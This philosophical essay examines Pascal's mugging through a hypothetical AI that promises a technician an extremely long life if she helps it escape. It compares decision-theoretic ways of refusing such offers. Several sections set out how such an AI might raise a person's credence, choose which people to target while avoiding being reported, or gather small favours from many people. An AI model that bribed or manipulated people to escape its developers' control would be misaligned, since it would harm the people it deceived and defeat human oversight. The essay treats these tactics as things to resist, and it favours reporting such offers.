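Beckstead and Thomas doubt that happy years have bounded value. They suppose that 10^10 happy years would bring someone extremely close to the limit, and ask her to choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

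The extra years add almost no value, so the additional second of misery outweighs them, and she should take the first bet. Beckstead and Thomas find this degree of risk aversion implausible, particularly since the probabilities are ordinary.

This drawback applies fully to the technician, and her lower ceiling makes it worse. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of her present life is good, the bounded function implies that she should prefer an even chance of 2,200 years to an even chance of 10^80 years whenever the longer life comes with one more second of misery on tails. She could defend the choice by saying that 2,200 years would give her almost everything she now cares about. Someone who accepts Parfit's view might find that believable. But she can't use this defence if her only reason for the ceiling is that it defeats muggers.

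Another problem is that if the total value of the world has a ceiling, the importance of helping people now depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, which depends partly on value that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people couldn't become trivial just because life had gone well in remote galaxies long ago. This objection doesn't apply to the technician, because happy years in other galaxies aren't part of her life and so don't bring its value closer to a ceiling.

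Her own past could cause a similar problem. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show an equally happy past, though its historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations faked them. A bounded view may favour an action that helps a few people only if the records are fake over one that helps everyone if they are real.

Suppose likewise that the technician has lived 3,000 years, and that the bounded function covers her whole life. She thinks there is a one in a billion chance that her memories are false and she is only 30. She can choose either 100 more years if her memories are true, or one more year if they are false. The second option has over 100 times the expected value, because at 3,000 she is so close to the ceiling that another century adds almost nothing. She should then plan as if her memories were false, even though they are almost certainly true.

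Counting only the years ahead avoids this problem, and someone who discounts her future already does that. But if the value of more life has a ceiling because people get bored, the calculation also has to include what she has already done.

### Uncertainty about the ceiling

The technician might be wrong to think the value of more life has a ceiling, and as the last section explained, a 1% credence that it has none can make her reckless. Suppose she is 99% confident in the bounded function and 1% confident that all years count equally, and that both views give the same value to a year now. If she averages the two views, weighting each by her confidence in it, her break-even credence for a million years falls from 4.7% to about 1 in 3,000. For a billion years, it is about 1 in 3 million.

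Beckstead and Thomas derive this result from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each view she takes seriously ranks options by expected utility, that her own preferences do too, and that she follows the views whenever they all agree. Every view, including the one with no ceiling, must then get some weight in her utility function.

She can have the same problem even if she is certain that there is a ceiling but unsure how high it is. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to a ceiling worth 100 present years, 1/4 to one worth 200, 1/8 to one worth 400, and so on. Every possible ceiling is finite, but each adds 50 years to the average, so the average is infinite. Her overall function is bounded only if she thinks very high ceilings are unlikely enough to keep the average finite.

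She can escape by acting only on the view she finds most likely. Beckstead and Thomas mention that she could also deny that there are any interesting rules for such cases. She may also question whether her ceiling is something she can be mistaken about. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory, shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, those preferences can be represented by a utility function whose expected value she maximises. A participant in *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* points out that the theorem leaves open whether that function is bounded. On this reading, the function only describes what she would choose, and if she firmly refused to stake her life on long odds, whatever the prize, that would be evidence that her function is bounded.

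A ceiling on the value of more life is a better answer when she is choosing for herself than when she is making a moral choice. When other people's lives are at stake, she may think there is a fact about their value that her preferences ought to match. She has more freedom to decide how much a millionth year of her own life matters to her, although anyone who thinks she has reason to care equally about all her years will still be drawn to the promise of a longer life.

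### Small requests and long threats

Even if the value of more life has a firm ceiling, a mugger can still ask for less or promise to help other people instead. If he wants only an hour of the technician's time and puts her in no danger, the bounded function gives a break-even credence of about 1 in 880,000 for a very long life. She may therefore give up the hour on a slim chance, but he can't keep lowering the credence she needs by promising more years.

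Threats are harder to resist than offers. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on how bad things can get is even less plausible than a limit on how good they can get, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. If the technician's utility function has a ceiling but no floor, someone can get her to agree to any demand by threatening her with a long enough period of suffering, however unlikely he is to carry out the threat.

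The lack of a floor also affects her answer to the AI's offer. Any AI able to keep her alive for 10^15 years could keep her alive in misery for just as long. Suppose she thinks that helping it escape creates a one in a billion chance of this, and that each bad year is as bad as a present year is good. The expected loss equals a million years of misery, whereas the most she can gain is worth about 100 years of happiness, so she should refuse. If she adds a floor so that such unlikely dangers don't determine her choices, she has to accept the coin example in reverse. Someone already facing almost the worst possible future would then risk vastly more suffering for a tiny improvement elsewhere.

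## Ignoring very small probabilities

A ceiling on the value of life doesn't protect the technician against threats unless she also adds a floor. She could handle both offers and threats by rejecting the argument's fourth premise and adopting *small-probability discounting*, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero, or nearly so. If she gives one chance in a billion to a promise of 10^15 happy years, and the same to a threat of 10^15 miserable ones, she can disregard both and still value all years equally.

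### Where to put the threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who devised the St Petersburg game, stated this rule in a 1714 letter, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". If the technician ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000, she stops counting after the 16th toss. Each toss she counts adds one year to her expected winnings, so she values the game at about 16 years rather than infinitely many.

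*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes the thresholds that later writers proposed. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people usually ignore that danger. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37, because he thought this difference worried nobody. Monton (2019) sets his threshold at roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion, near the chance that a fair coin lands tails about 50 times in a row.

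These thresholds give very different advice to the people in the earlier examples.

| Threshold | The technician in the opening example (1 in 100,000) | The sceptical technician (1 in 100 million) | Bostrom's Pascal (1 in 10 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | ignores the promise | ignores it | ignores it |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | counts it | ignores it | ignores it |
| Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion | counts it | counts it | ignores it |

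Monton thinks everyone should ignore small enough probabilities, but that people can reasonably set different thresholds. The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014) thinks people may ignore them but don't have to. He also lets the threshold vary with the situation, and in a gamble with finitely many outcomes it can be lower than the probability of every outcome. The technician's gamble has three outcomes, so the mugging might still work under Smith's version.

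Buffon's reasoning is also weaker than it looks. People may ignore the risk of dying today because they can do little about it. They might still care about an equally small chance that they could change, as drivers do when they put on seat belts.

### The threshold in the standard case

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the rule works well in the standard case. Suppose the AI promises 10^15 years and the technician's credence is one in a billion. Accepting has an expected value of about a million years. Under the rule, however, she treats the promise as certain to fail, so accepting is worth only 36 years, and she refuses and keeps her 40. The AI can't change this by promising more years.

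If it promises 1,000 years and her credence is 1%, the threshold makes no difference, and she accepts because accepting is worth 46 years. The rule therefore blocks the mugging without changing her choice in the ordinary gamble.

### Splitting outcomes

However, her answer depends on how finely she divides the possible outcomes. Suppose that, if the AI keeps its word, she is equally likely to die in any of the next 2,000 years. Her 1% credence divides into 2,000 chances of 1 in 200,000. Each is below the threshold, so she should ignore the same promise she has just accepted. She should also ignore every possible result of refusing if, having refused, she is equally likely to die in any hour of the next 80 years, because each hour of death has a probability of about 1 in 700,000.

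Kosonen considers grouping outcomes together when a person prefers none of them to the others. This removes irrelevant details, but the technician prefers each outcome with an extra hour to the one before it, so her outcomes stay separate. She could lower her threshold until some of them were likely enough to count. Lowering the threshold doesn't help with an ideal dart that might hit any point on a board, because its chance of hitting each point is zero.

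The same problem affects ordinary decisions. A reader of Kaj Sotala's online post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagines a diet that adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time ignores them all, although she has about a 63% chance of catching at least one if the risks are independent.

Ignoring improbable outcomes can also make a worse option look better. In one of Kosonen's examples, lottery A gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100, while lottery B gives a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. B is better because it replaces a 1% chance of $10 with a 1% chance of $100. But someone who ignores outcomes with probabilities below 3% disregards the $100 prizes and picks A.

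### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version of the rule, *tail discounting*, that avoids these mistakes. For each option, the technician ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. She sets aside any outcome so good that her chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and any so bad that her chance of doing at least that badly is below it. She then compares her options by the expected value of what is left, and uses the outcomes she set aside only to break ties.

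How finely she divides the outcomes no longer matters. If the AI promises about 1,000 years and her credence is 1%, her chance of living at least another century thanks to the AI stays close to 1%, however many possible dates of death she lists. Tail discounting also ranks lottery B above lottery A.

Ignoring very small probabilities leads to an extreme form of timidity. Suppose someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 can have either one extra day of life, with a probability just above that threshold, or 10^15 extra years, with a probability just below it. Under this rule, she should choose the day. No finite number of extra years would change that, even if the two probabilities differed by less than one part in a trillion.

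If her credence is just above the threshold, say 2 in 100,000, and she values all years equally, the promise of some finite number of years is still worth risking everything for. Under Monton's much lower threshold, she could stake her life on odds of 1 in a quadrillion. A vague threshold would make the change less abrupt, and Kosonen thinks this helps somewhat. But wherever the vague region lies, it will still allow some gambles that seem absurd or rule out some that seem sensible.

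Her protection also depends on what else might happen to her. Suppose she already has a 1% chance of living 10^15 years without the AI's help, and the AI asks only for an hour of her time, at no risk to her. A life that long is no longer one of her extreme outcomes, so a further one-in-a-billion chance of it counts and is worth about a million years to her. She could apply the threshold to what she gains or loses from the offer instead of to her total lifespan. But Kosonen points out that such a rule must sometimes favour an option that gives a lower chance of doing well, whatever standard one sets for "well".

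### A money pump

Someone who uses tail discounting will also sometimes pay for something she could have had for free. Kosonen shows this with a *money pump*, a series of choices that each seem reasonable to the person making them but together leave her with a sure loss.

Suppose the technician's threshold is 1%, so she ignores the best 1% and the worst 1% of possible outcomes. She holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1 and a 2% chance of committing her to a coin toss, which pays $1 on heads and costs her $1 million on tails. If she ends up facing the toss, a dealer will let her cancel it for free.

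1. She knows that she would cancel the toss, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far above her threshold.
2. If she could somehow be sure of *not* cancelling, the ticket would give her a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The loss is exactly the worst 1%, so she would set it aside and value the ticket at $1.
3. If she cancels, she has a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. After she sets aside the extremes, she has $1 in 97 of the remaining 98 cases, so the ticket is worth about 99 cents.
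4. The dealer now offers to take away her right to cancel, for half a cent. This leaves her with a ticket worth 99.5 cents, so she pays.

She could have kept the same ticket and the half cent by refusing to pay and then letting the toss go ahead. She has also paid to give up her protection against a $1 million loss. The dealer could make the loss a billion dollars without changing her decision. If her threshold were lower, he would only have to make the toss less likely and the prize larger.

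She might avoid paying by resolving at the start never to cancel, and sticking to it. But if the toss came up, she would have to accept a 50% chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends this, and shows that the loss can be made both enormous and almost certain. The technician could instead ignore her future choices and take whatever looks best at each step. She would avoid a loss in this series, but not in another that Kosonen describes, which runs in reverse order.

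Expected-value reasoners with unbounded utility functions can also be money-pumped. Suppose one of them owns a St Petersburg game with slightly improved prizes. She knows that, whatever it pays, she will give up the winnings and $100 to play an ordinary St Petersburg game. So she pays $50 now to receive no further offers, although she could have kept the improved game for nothing. Money pumps are therefore a poor reason to go back to unlimited expected value. However, the discounter's mistake requires only a ticket and a coin, while hers requires a game with no largest prize, which nobody could really offer.

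Another of Sotala's readers suggests a simpler scheme, an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets, in which every ticket holder receives $1 except one, who must pay $20,000. People who ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance will take part, and the organiser makes $10,001. An AI that knew the technician's threshold could likewise ask for a thousand favours, each with slightly less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing her. If she considered them one at a time, she would accept about a 1% risk of death without ever taking it into account.

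Groups can make the same mistake. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. Similarly, an AI that needed a little help from each of a million people could get it, because each person might ignore the small chance that her own help would lead to disaster.

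### What is likely to happen in a lifetime

In a post, Sotala tries to base a threshold on the fact that a person may make too few bets in her lifetime for her average result to approach the expected value. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and the chance that he will deliver is 1 in 10^21. Someone who accepted such a deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals and almost certainly never win. Sotala therefore suggests multiplying the probability by the number of such deals a person could make in her life, and ignoring the probability if the result is less than one.

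Sotala admits that a threshold of one is probably too high, since most drivers expect fewer than one serious crash in their lives and would stop wearing seat belts. A lower threshold, such as 0.001, would need some other justification. One reader imagines a catastrophe that strikes every 80.01 years. Someone who lives for 80 years would ignore it, but if it struck every 79.99 years, she would have to devote her life to preventing it. Another reader considers phasing in the threshold gradually, but realises that if the catastrophe were bad enough, this would only move the sudden change to something like once in 8,000 years.

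When the prize is a longer life, it is also unclear which lifetime the technician should use. Suppose she could take one comparable gamble a day.

- In her present 40 years, she could take about 14,600, so she ignores any chance below 1 in 14,600.
- In the promised 10^15 years, she could take so many that she would expect a one-in-a-billion chance to come up about 365 million times. The promise has lowered the threshold that was supposed to block it.
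- If she accepts the offer at a credence of one in a billion, her expected lifetime is about a million years. She would then expect 0.37 wins, so she ignores the promise. But the AI can raise this to 3.7 wins by promising 10^16 years.

Her present lifetime seems the right one to use, because she would get the longer series of gambles only after winning this one. She couldn't repeat the standard case for long anyway, since each attempt has about a 10% chance of killing her and she could expect to make about ten.

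But this argument also rules out gambles that seem sensible. The technician will probably receive only one survival offer in her life, and with one attempt, any probability below 100% gives less than one expected win, so she would have to ignore even a 90% chance of a cure. She could group the offer with the other risks she takes, as one reader suggests for car crashes and fires. But her threshold would then depend on which risks she included, which is the splitting problem again.

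### Giving small probabilities less weight

Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* lets a cautious person give small probabilities less weight without ignoring them. The person values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by r(q), where q is the chance of doing at least that well and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose the technician values all years equally and squares her probabilities, so that r(q) = q². In the standard case, she has roughly a 90% chance of getting at least her 40 years, which is worth 0.81 × 40, or 32.4. The promise adds p²N. Accepting and refusing are therefore equally good when p²N is about 7.6, so that

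p ≈ √(7.6/N).

| Further years promised (N) | Break-even credence by expected value | Break-even credence with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| 1 million | 4 in a million | 0.28% |
| 10^15 | 4 in 10^15 | about 1 in 11 million |

This much caution would stop her from accepting most of the promises an AI could plausibly keep, but a mugger can still overcome it by promising enough years. If her credence in his promise is one in a billion, he has to promise more than 7.6 × 10^18 years.

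Beckstead and Thomas explain why other risk functions have the same weakness. A prize y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is worth r(p) × u(y), where r is the risk function and u is the utility function. As long as r(p) is above zero, a large enough u(y) can make up for a small p. Preventing this requires either a bounded utility function or small-probability discounting, where r(p) is zero or infinitely close to zero for small p. With the bounded function from the last section, squaring the probabilities raises the lowest break-even credence from 4.7% to about 26%.

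### Stochastic dominance

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) replaces expected value with a weaker requirement based on *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible payoff, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that much or more, and for some payoff it gives a higher chance. For instance, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The tails ticket is worse when the coin lands heads, but both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket can pay $2.

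Under almost every theory of choice, people should reject dominated options. Tarsney goes further and proposes that they may choose any undominated option. This seems too permissive, because a rescuer could turn down a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 51% chance of saving ten, as neither option dominates the other.

Tarsney answers that people seldom know how good the world already is. Suppose someone cares about the total value in the world, including everything she can't affect. She is very unsure of that total, and her uncertainty doesn't depend on what she chooses. If probability doesn't fall too quickly as totals become more extreme, enough of this *background uncertainty* makes an option with higher expected value dominate its rivals. Much more background uncertainty is needed if the option's advantage depends on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff.

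In the standard case, years of life add to the background total, and her uncertainty about this total follows a double-exponential curve, which falls away at the same steady rate on both sides of its centre. Let ρ be the average distance from the centre, and p her credence in the AI's promise. For accepting to dominate refusing, ρ must be at least about 4/p years, however many years the AI promises. If the promise is 1,000 years and her credence is 1%, a ρ of about 470 years is enough. If her credence is one in a billion, ρ must be about 4 billion years. With a ρ of a million years, she would have to accept the 1,000-year offer but could refuse the mugger.

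Tarsney's argument for this background uncertainty covers only people who care at least partly about the total value in the world. A technician who cares only about her own life doesn't have it. She may be unsure how long she would live anyway, but that is mostly a matter of decades, and the number of years can't fall below zero. Those years also depend on her choice, because she loses them if the AI kills her today.

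Accepting can never dominate refusing for her, because it lowers her chance of being alive tomorrow. Refusing can't dominate accepting either, as long as there is some chance that the AI will give her a longer life than she could otherwise have. Tarsney's rule therefore lets her either accept or refuse an offer of 10^15 years at a credence of one in a billion. It would even let her refuse a million years at a credence of 99%.

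### Raising her credence above the threshold

If the technician uses a threshold, the AI gains nothing by promising her more years while her credence is below it, but it can still try to raise her credence. Going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 would make her a thousand times more confident, which takes about ten doublings of the odds. Even at a credence of 1 in 50,000, when she would be 99.998% sure that the AI wouldn't deliver, a million years would be worth the risk.

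Admitting that she might have misjudged the AI could be enough. If the AI convinces her that the generous estimates have even a 1 in 500 chance of being right, her overall credence in the million-year promise reaches 1 in 100,000.

She might reply that she *knows* the AI is lying. Kosonen discusses a rule under which people set aside whatever they know to be false before they calculate expected value. But people can lose such knowledge when they get new evidence. A person may know that her lottery ticket won't match all seven numbers, and stop knowing it once the first five match. Similarly, the technician could stop knowing that the AI is lying if it kept a few small promises.

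A threshold of 1% would make her much harder to persuade. But she would also ignore a 1 in 200 chance that a minor operation would kill her.

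## Other routes to a long life, and refusing by rule

A threshold changes how the technician treats small probabilities. She could instead keep using expected value and estimate more carefully what refusing would give her. The standard case assumes she would get only 40 years, which may be too low.

### Rewards that might follow a refusal

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a Stranger helps Pascal after his formulas have failed. He asks the mugger to imagine that one of the mugger's friends gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has insisted that nothing possible has a probability of zero, so he can't assign zero to this either. Pascal decides that a reward for refusing is just as likely as the one the mugger promised, so the two cancel and he keeps his wallet.

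On this view, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility that comes with accepting, while Pascal overlooks the similar ones that come with refusing. The Stranger still lets Pascal take small chances into account. Pascal counts the slight harm that his driving might do to the climate, since staying at home carries no matching harm, and he steps back from the mugger in case the man hits him. The mugger objects that the chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but the Stranger answers that moving away makes each of these chances smaller. The reply therefore avoids the splitting problem that thresholds face.

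It does need the two sides to match very closely. Let a be the technician's chance of getting N more years if she accepts, and r her chance of getting them if she refuses. In the standard case, accepting is worth about 36 + a(N + 4) years and refusing is worth 40 + rN. When N is large, she should accept if

a − r > 4/N.

The break-even credence now applies to the difference between the two chances. If the promise is 10^15 years and both chances are about one in a billion, they must agree to within 4 parts in a million, or the difference will determine the choice. Yudkowsky made this objection when he introduced the problem. He thought an AI that actually calculated the probabilities would act on any tiny difference that remained.

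Opposite outcomes can seem about equally likely when someone has no evidence either way. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might conceivably cause vast suffering in some world outside ours. Nobody avoids typing them, because they might just as easily prevent it. But the mugger has made a promise, which is at least weak evidence about what will happen if Pascal pays. Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with such powers would be unlikely to ask for a wallet, so the request is evidence against the mugger's claim. If they are right, the chances still don't balance, but the difference favours refusing. They concede that if the chances don't balance, perhaps Pascal should take the offer.

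The technician's case is even less symmetrical. Her AI needs something from her, and it is easy to see how her help could let it gain power and then keep her alive. There is no similar story about a stranger who rewards people for turning down AIs. She needs a more ordinary reason to think that refusing could also bring her a long life.

### A long life without the deal

If ageing is curable and uploading is possible, medical researchers might also develop the technology, perhaps with the help of AI systems that other people had tested and had good reason to trust. The technician could then have her long life without making a deal.

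Suppose she thinks that refusing leaves her a 5% chance of living another 10^15 years, and that the AI has a 1% chance of keeping its promise if she accepts. If it breaks the promise, her chance of living that long some other way drops from 5% to 2%, because the AI may kill her or wreck the research she was relying on. Her total chance if she accepts is then about 3%, so accepting loses her 2% of 10^15 years, or 2 × 10^13 expected years. The 40 years she started with hardly affect the comparison.

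If the AI now raises its promise to 10^16 years and her chances stay the same, she loses ten times as much by accepting. The mugger's usual method of raising the prize works against him here, because a bigger prize makes it more important to choose the likelier way of getting it.

More generally, let p be her credence in the AI's promise, and let k be the fraction of her other chance that survives if the AI breaks it. For a very large N, she should accept only if p + (1 − p)kr is greater than r, which means that

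p > r(1 − k) / (1 − kr).

This figure no longer depends on N, so the AI can't lower it by promising more. In the standard case k is at most 0.9, because a broken promise carries a 10% risk of immediate death. k would be lower if an escaped AI also hindered other research.

| Chance of an equally long life if she refuses | Credence needed if nine tenths of that chance survives a broken promise | If half survives | If none survives |
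|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million |

Someone with a 5% chance of a long life by another route should refuse the AI's offer, even if they accept the generous numbers and so give the AI a 1 in 200 chance of delivering.

The technician in the opening example needs much less than that. Her credence in the million-year promise was 1 in 100,000, which was enough for her to accept. Suppose she also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of living a million years without the AI's help. That chance is worth 100 years, so refusing gives her an expected 140 years in total. If she accepts, she gains an expected 10 years from the AI's promise but loses a tenth of the 140, leaving her with 136.

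She can refuse without being very optimistic about the other routes, because two of her four doubts about the offer apply to them as well. If uploading is impossible, or if the person who wakes up isn't her, nobody else can give her 10^15 years either. She therefore needs to consider only the cases where the technology works and she survives it. In these cases, on the sceptical numbers, the AI has a one in a million chance of gaining enough power and keeping its word. She should refuse if there is more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone else would give her a life that long.

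The other route has to lead to a life of similar length. A cure for ageing might give her 1,400 years, while the AI promises 10^15. But during those 1,400 years she might gain a way to live much longer, such as reliable backups. If she puts the chance of a cure in her lifetime at 10%, and the chance that she could then get reliable backups at 1%, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the longer life.

The AI could also promise more years than physics seems to allow. It could keep that promise only if physicists were wrong, in which case other people might also discover how to live that long. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal similarly says that two scenarios aren't independent if both break the known laws of nature.

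I find this reply much better than the original one about the mugger's friends. It requires only that one chance be clearly larger than another, not that the two match exactly, and a person can give reasons for thinking so.

### When refusing leaves little to protect

The reply is weakest for someone who is close to death. Suppose the technician has six months to live and a 1 in a million chance of living a million years without the AI. If she refuses, she can expect to live 18 months on average. A 10% risk of immediate death would reduce that by about eight weeks, so she should accept the million-year offer if her credence in it is above about 1 in 7 million. When she had 40 years left and a 1 in 10,000 chance without the AI, the threshold was about 1 in 70,000. An AI looking for help would therefore do better to approach a dying person than a healthy one.

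The reply can also fail when the request is small. If the AI asks for only an hour of her time, and giving it doesn't harm her other prospects, then k is 1 and the formula gives zero. She keeps her 5% chance either way, and the AI's promise adds a little to it if she accepts. This is the same problem as Bostrom's original, in which the mugger asks for a wallet.

She may also think that someone else will help the AI if she doesn't. Any damage to medical research would then happen anyway, so it wouldn't be a reason for her to refuse, but her own 10% risk of being killed still would be.

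The reply gives her a reason to turn down this AI, but she is still as reckless as before, and someone offering to improve her other prospects can exploit that. If she values all years equally and hopes to live another 10^15, a clinic could sell her an extra one-in-a-billion chance of doing so for everything she owns, because she would value that chance as much as a million years of life.

### What happens to people who accept

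So far she has taken the offer as given, but the offers a person receives depend partly on how others expect her to respond. One of Yudkowsky's readers worried that if he gave in to very unlikely threats, anyone could control him by naming a big enough number, and that once others learned this he would have no acceptable choices left.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 survival offers is honest. The technician then becomes known for accepting them, and a hundred times as many dishonest offerers get in touch with her, while the number of honest ones stays the same. For each honest offer she now gets 99,900 false ones, so her credence in any one of them should fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. If false offers multiply by m and the honest share starts at h, the new credence is

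h / (h + m(1 − h)).

In the standard case, she should accept any promise of more than about 4,000 years if her credence is 1 in 1,000, or more than about 400,000 years if it is 1 in 100,000. Her reputation has made her harder to persuade, but an AI can make up for this by promising 100 times as many years.

The model is more useful for judging a policy of accepting every offer. She can expect only about ten broken promises before one kills her, so her chance of getting an honest offer first is about 1 in 100 if nobody knows her policy and 1 in 10,000 if everybody does. If everybody knows, refusing every offer is the better policy as long as it leaves her more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally long life, however long that life is. Reputation and the other routes to a long life together make a much stronger case for refusing than reputation does alone.

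### How fraudsters choose their targets

The hundredfold increase is an assumption, but research on fraud gives some idea of what it would depend on. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, modelled the choice facing someone who runs an advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum now for the promise of a fortune later. An attack on a good target brings a net gain of G, and an attack on anyone else loses C. If d is the share of good targets in the population, attacking everyone pays only when

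d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are good targets, for example, the gain from each has to be more than 99 times the loss from a failed attempt.

Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the fraudster must then spend hours corresponding with everyone who answers. Herley thinks perhaps 1 person in 10,000 or 100,000 will send money, and maybe fewer. The fraudster's main problem is therefore the people who reply, take up his time and then see through him. An absurd story about stolen millions in Nigeria drives nearly all of them away at the start. A more believable email would get more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but it would make less money.

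On one website that collects such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because fraudsters may be copying one another. Herley inferred the fraudsters' reasoning from the model instead of observing them at work.

A promise of a million years might also put off everyone who would later back out. But an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, so it may have less need to save time. Under the model, the best strategy when a failed attempt has no downside is to approach everyone, as spammers do. An AI that was already free and hard to trace might be in this position and would gain nothing by leaving the sceptics alone.

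An AI that is still running on its developers' servers has more to lose, because anyone it approaches might report it. If getting caught is as bad for it as escaping is good, it should approach a randomly chosen person only if more than half of people would agree. Otherwise it has to pick out the people most likely to agree. Herley mentions that people who have fallen for a Nigerian fraud may be more likely to fall for a second one that offers to recover their money. A technician who had accepted one strange offer, or had written online that she would, might attract an AI's attention in the same way.

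Under the model, people who refuse may also protect those who wouldn't. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the fraudster can tell a random good target from a random bad one 90% of the time. When good targets make up 10% of the population, he successfully attacks about 8% of the population. When they make up 1%, he succeeds with only 0.34%, about 24 times fewer, because the doubtful cases are no longer worth attacking. If most technicians refused such offers and reported them, an AI would have less reason to approach the few who might accept. Reporting matters more than refusing here, because an unreported refusal does the AI very little harm.

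### Arguments she can't refute

A policy of refusal also helps when the other side argues better than she does. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped, because they were just as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones on this subject, and decided to believe the professors.

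Alexander points out that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true. So if a dishonest AI could argue for itself as well as an honest one, the AI's arguments shouldn't change the technician's credence. If she reasons this way, the AI can't argue her credence up past a threshold, but it can still raise her credence by doing something that a dishonest AI would be unlikely to do.

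Her old credence may already be too high, though. At 1 in 100 million, a promise of a billion years tempts an expected-value reasoner before the AI has argued for anything. She needs permission to refuse without answering the expected-value argument, and Alexander seems to give her that. He says he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging or met anyone who lived as if it were sound. The technician can likewise admit that she doesn't know which of the four premises is false and still refuse to copy the files.

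People who refuse arguments by rule will sometimes reject the truth. Alexander accepts that only the few who follow arguments wherever they lead can discover that something everybody believes is wrong, but he also thinks they are more likely to become cranks or terrorists. He applies the rule mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. I think an AI's account of its own motives, given in private to someone it wants something from, is a good candidate for the same treatment.

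Doctors offer a more practical model. They often ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated the work and someone has reviewed all the results. This irritates people, but Alexander cites estimates that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. The technician could similarly show the AI's message to its developers. A good argument for trusting the AI should still be convincing after they have examined it.

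### Paying with other people's lives

The price matters as well as the prize, and the technician's AI is asking her to put other people in danger.

Suppose that helping it escape creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it kills all eight billion people. The expected loss is eight million lives, or 320 million years of life if each victim loses 40 years. A promise of 10^15 years, which she gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of being kept, is worth 10 billion expected years. She should therefore accept, even if she counts the victims' years exactly like her own.

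That calculation gives other people no chance of the long life she hopes for. If they too have a 5% chance of living 10^15 years without this AI, the expected loss is 4 × 10^20 years, or 40 billion times her expected gain. She could favour herself a great deal and still have to refuse. Promising her a longer life won't help the AI as long as everyone else might also live that long. An impartial expected-value reasoner therefore has a strong reason to refuse, but that reason depends on how likely everyone else is to live a long life. Someone who cares only about herself doesn't have this reason to refuse.

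Most people would object to the bargain without doing any of this arithmetic. A patient who needs a new heart may not kill her neighbour to get one, even if it would keep her alive for a thousand years instead of ten. A moral rule of this kind removes an option before anyone compares expected values, so it makes no difference how many years the AI promises.

The rule is harder to state when the harm is only a risk. Nearly everything people do has some small chance of killing somebody, so a ban on all such risks would stop the technician from driving to work. She could instead refuse to extend her own life by exposing many people to a serious risk of death without their agreement. Helping an untrustworthy AI escape clearly breaks this rule. But she has to decide how large a risk counts as serious, which brings back the problem with thresholds.

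The rule also covers only some offers. It doesn't forbid her to risk her own life or give a mugger her savings. If the AI also promises long lives to a billion other people, she would no longer be acting only for her own survival. She would have to ask whether those people were more likely to get long lives with this AI or without it, and the answer might well be the same as it was for her.

### Whether the policy can be justified

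Suppose the technician adopts a policy of refusing every survival offer, and then the AI promises her 10^15 years. If she reasons by expected value, she will compare this policy with one that makes a single exception. Refusing every offer probably has the higher expected value if it leaves her a good chance of a long life anyway. If it leaves her little chance, the exception may look far better, and she can't use the policy as a reason to ignore this if she justified the policy by its expected value.

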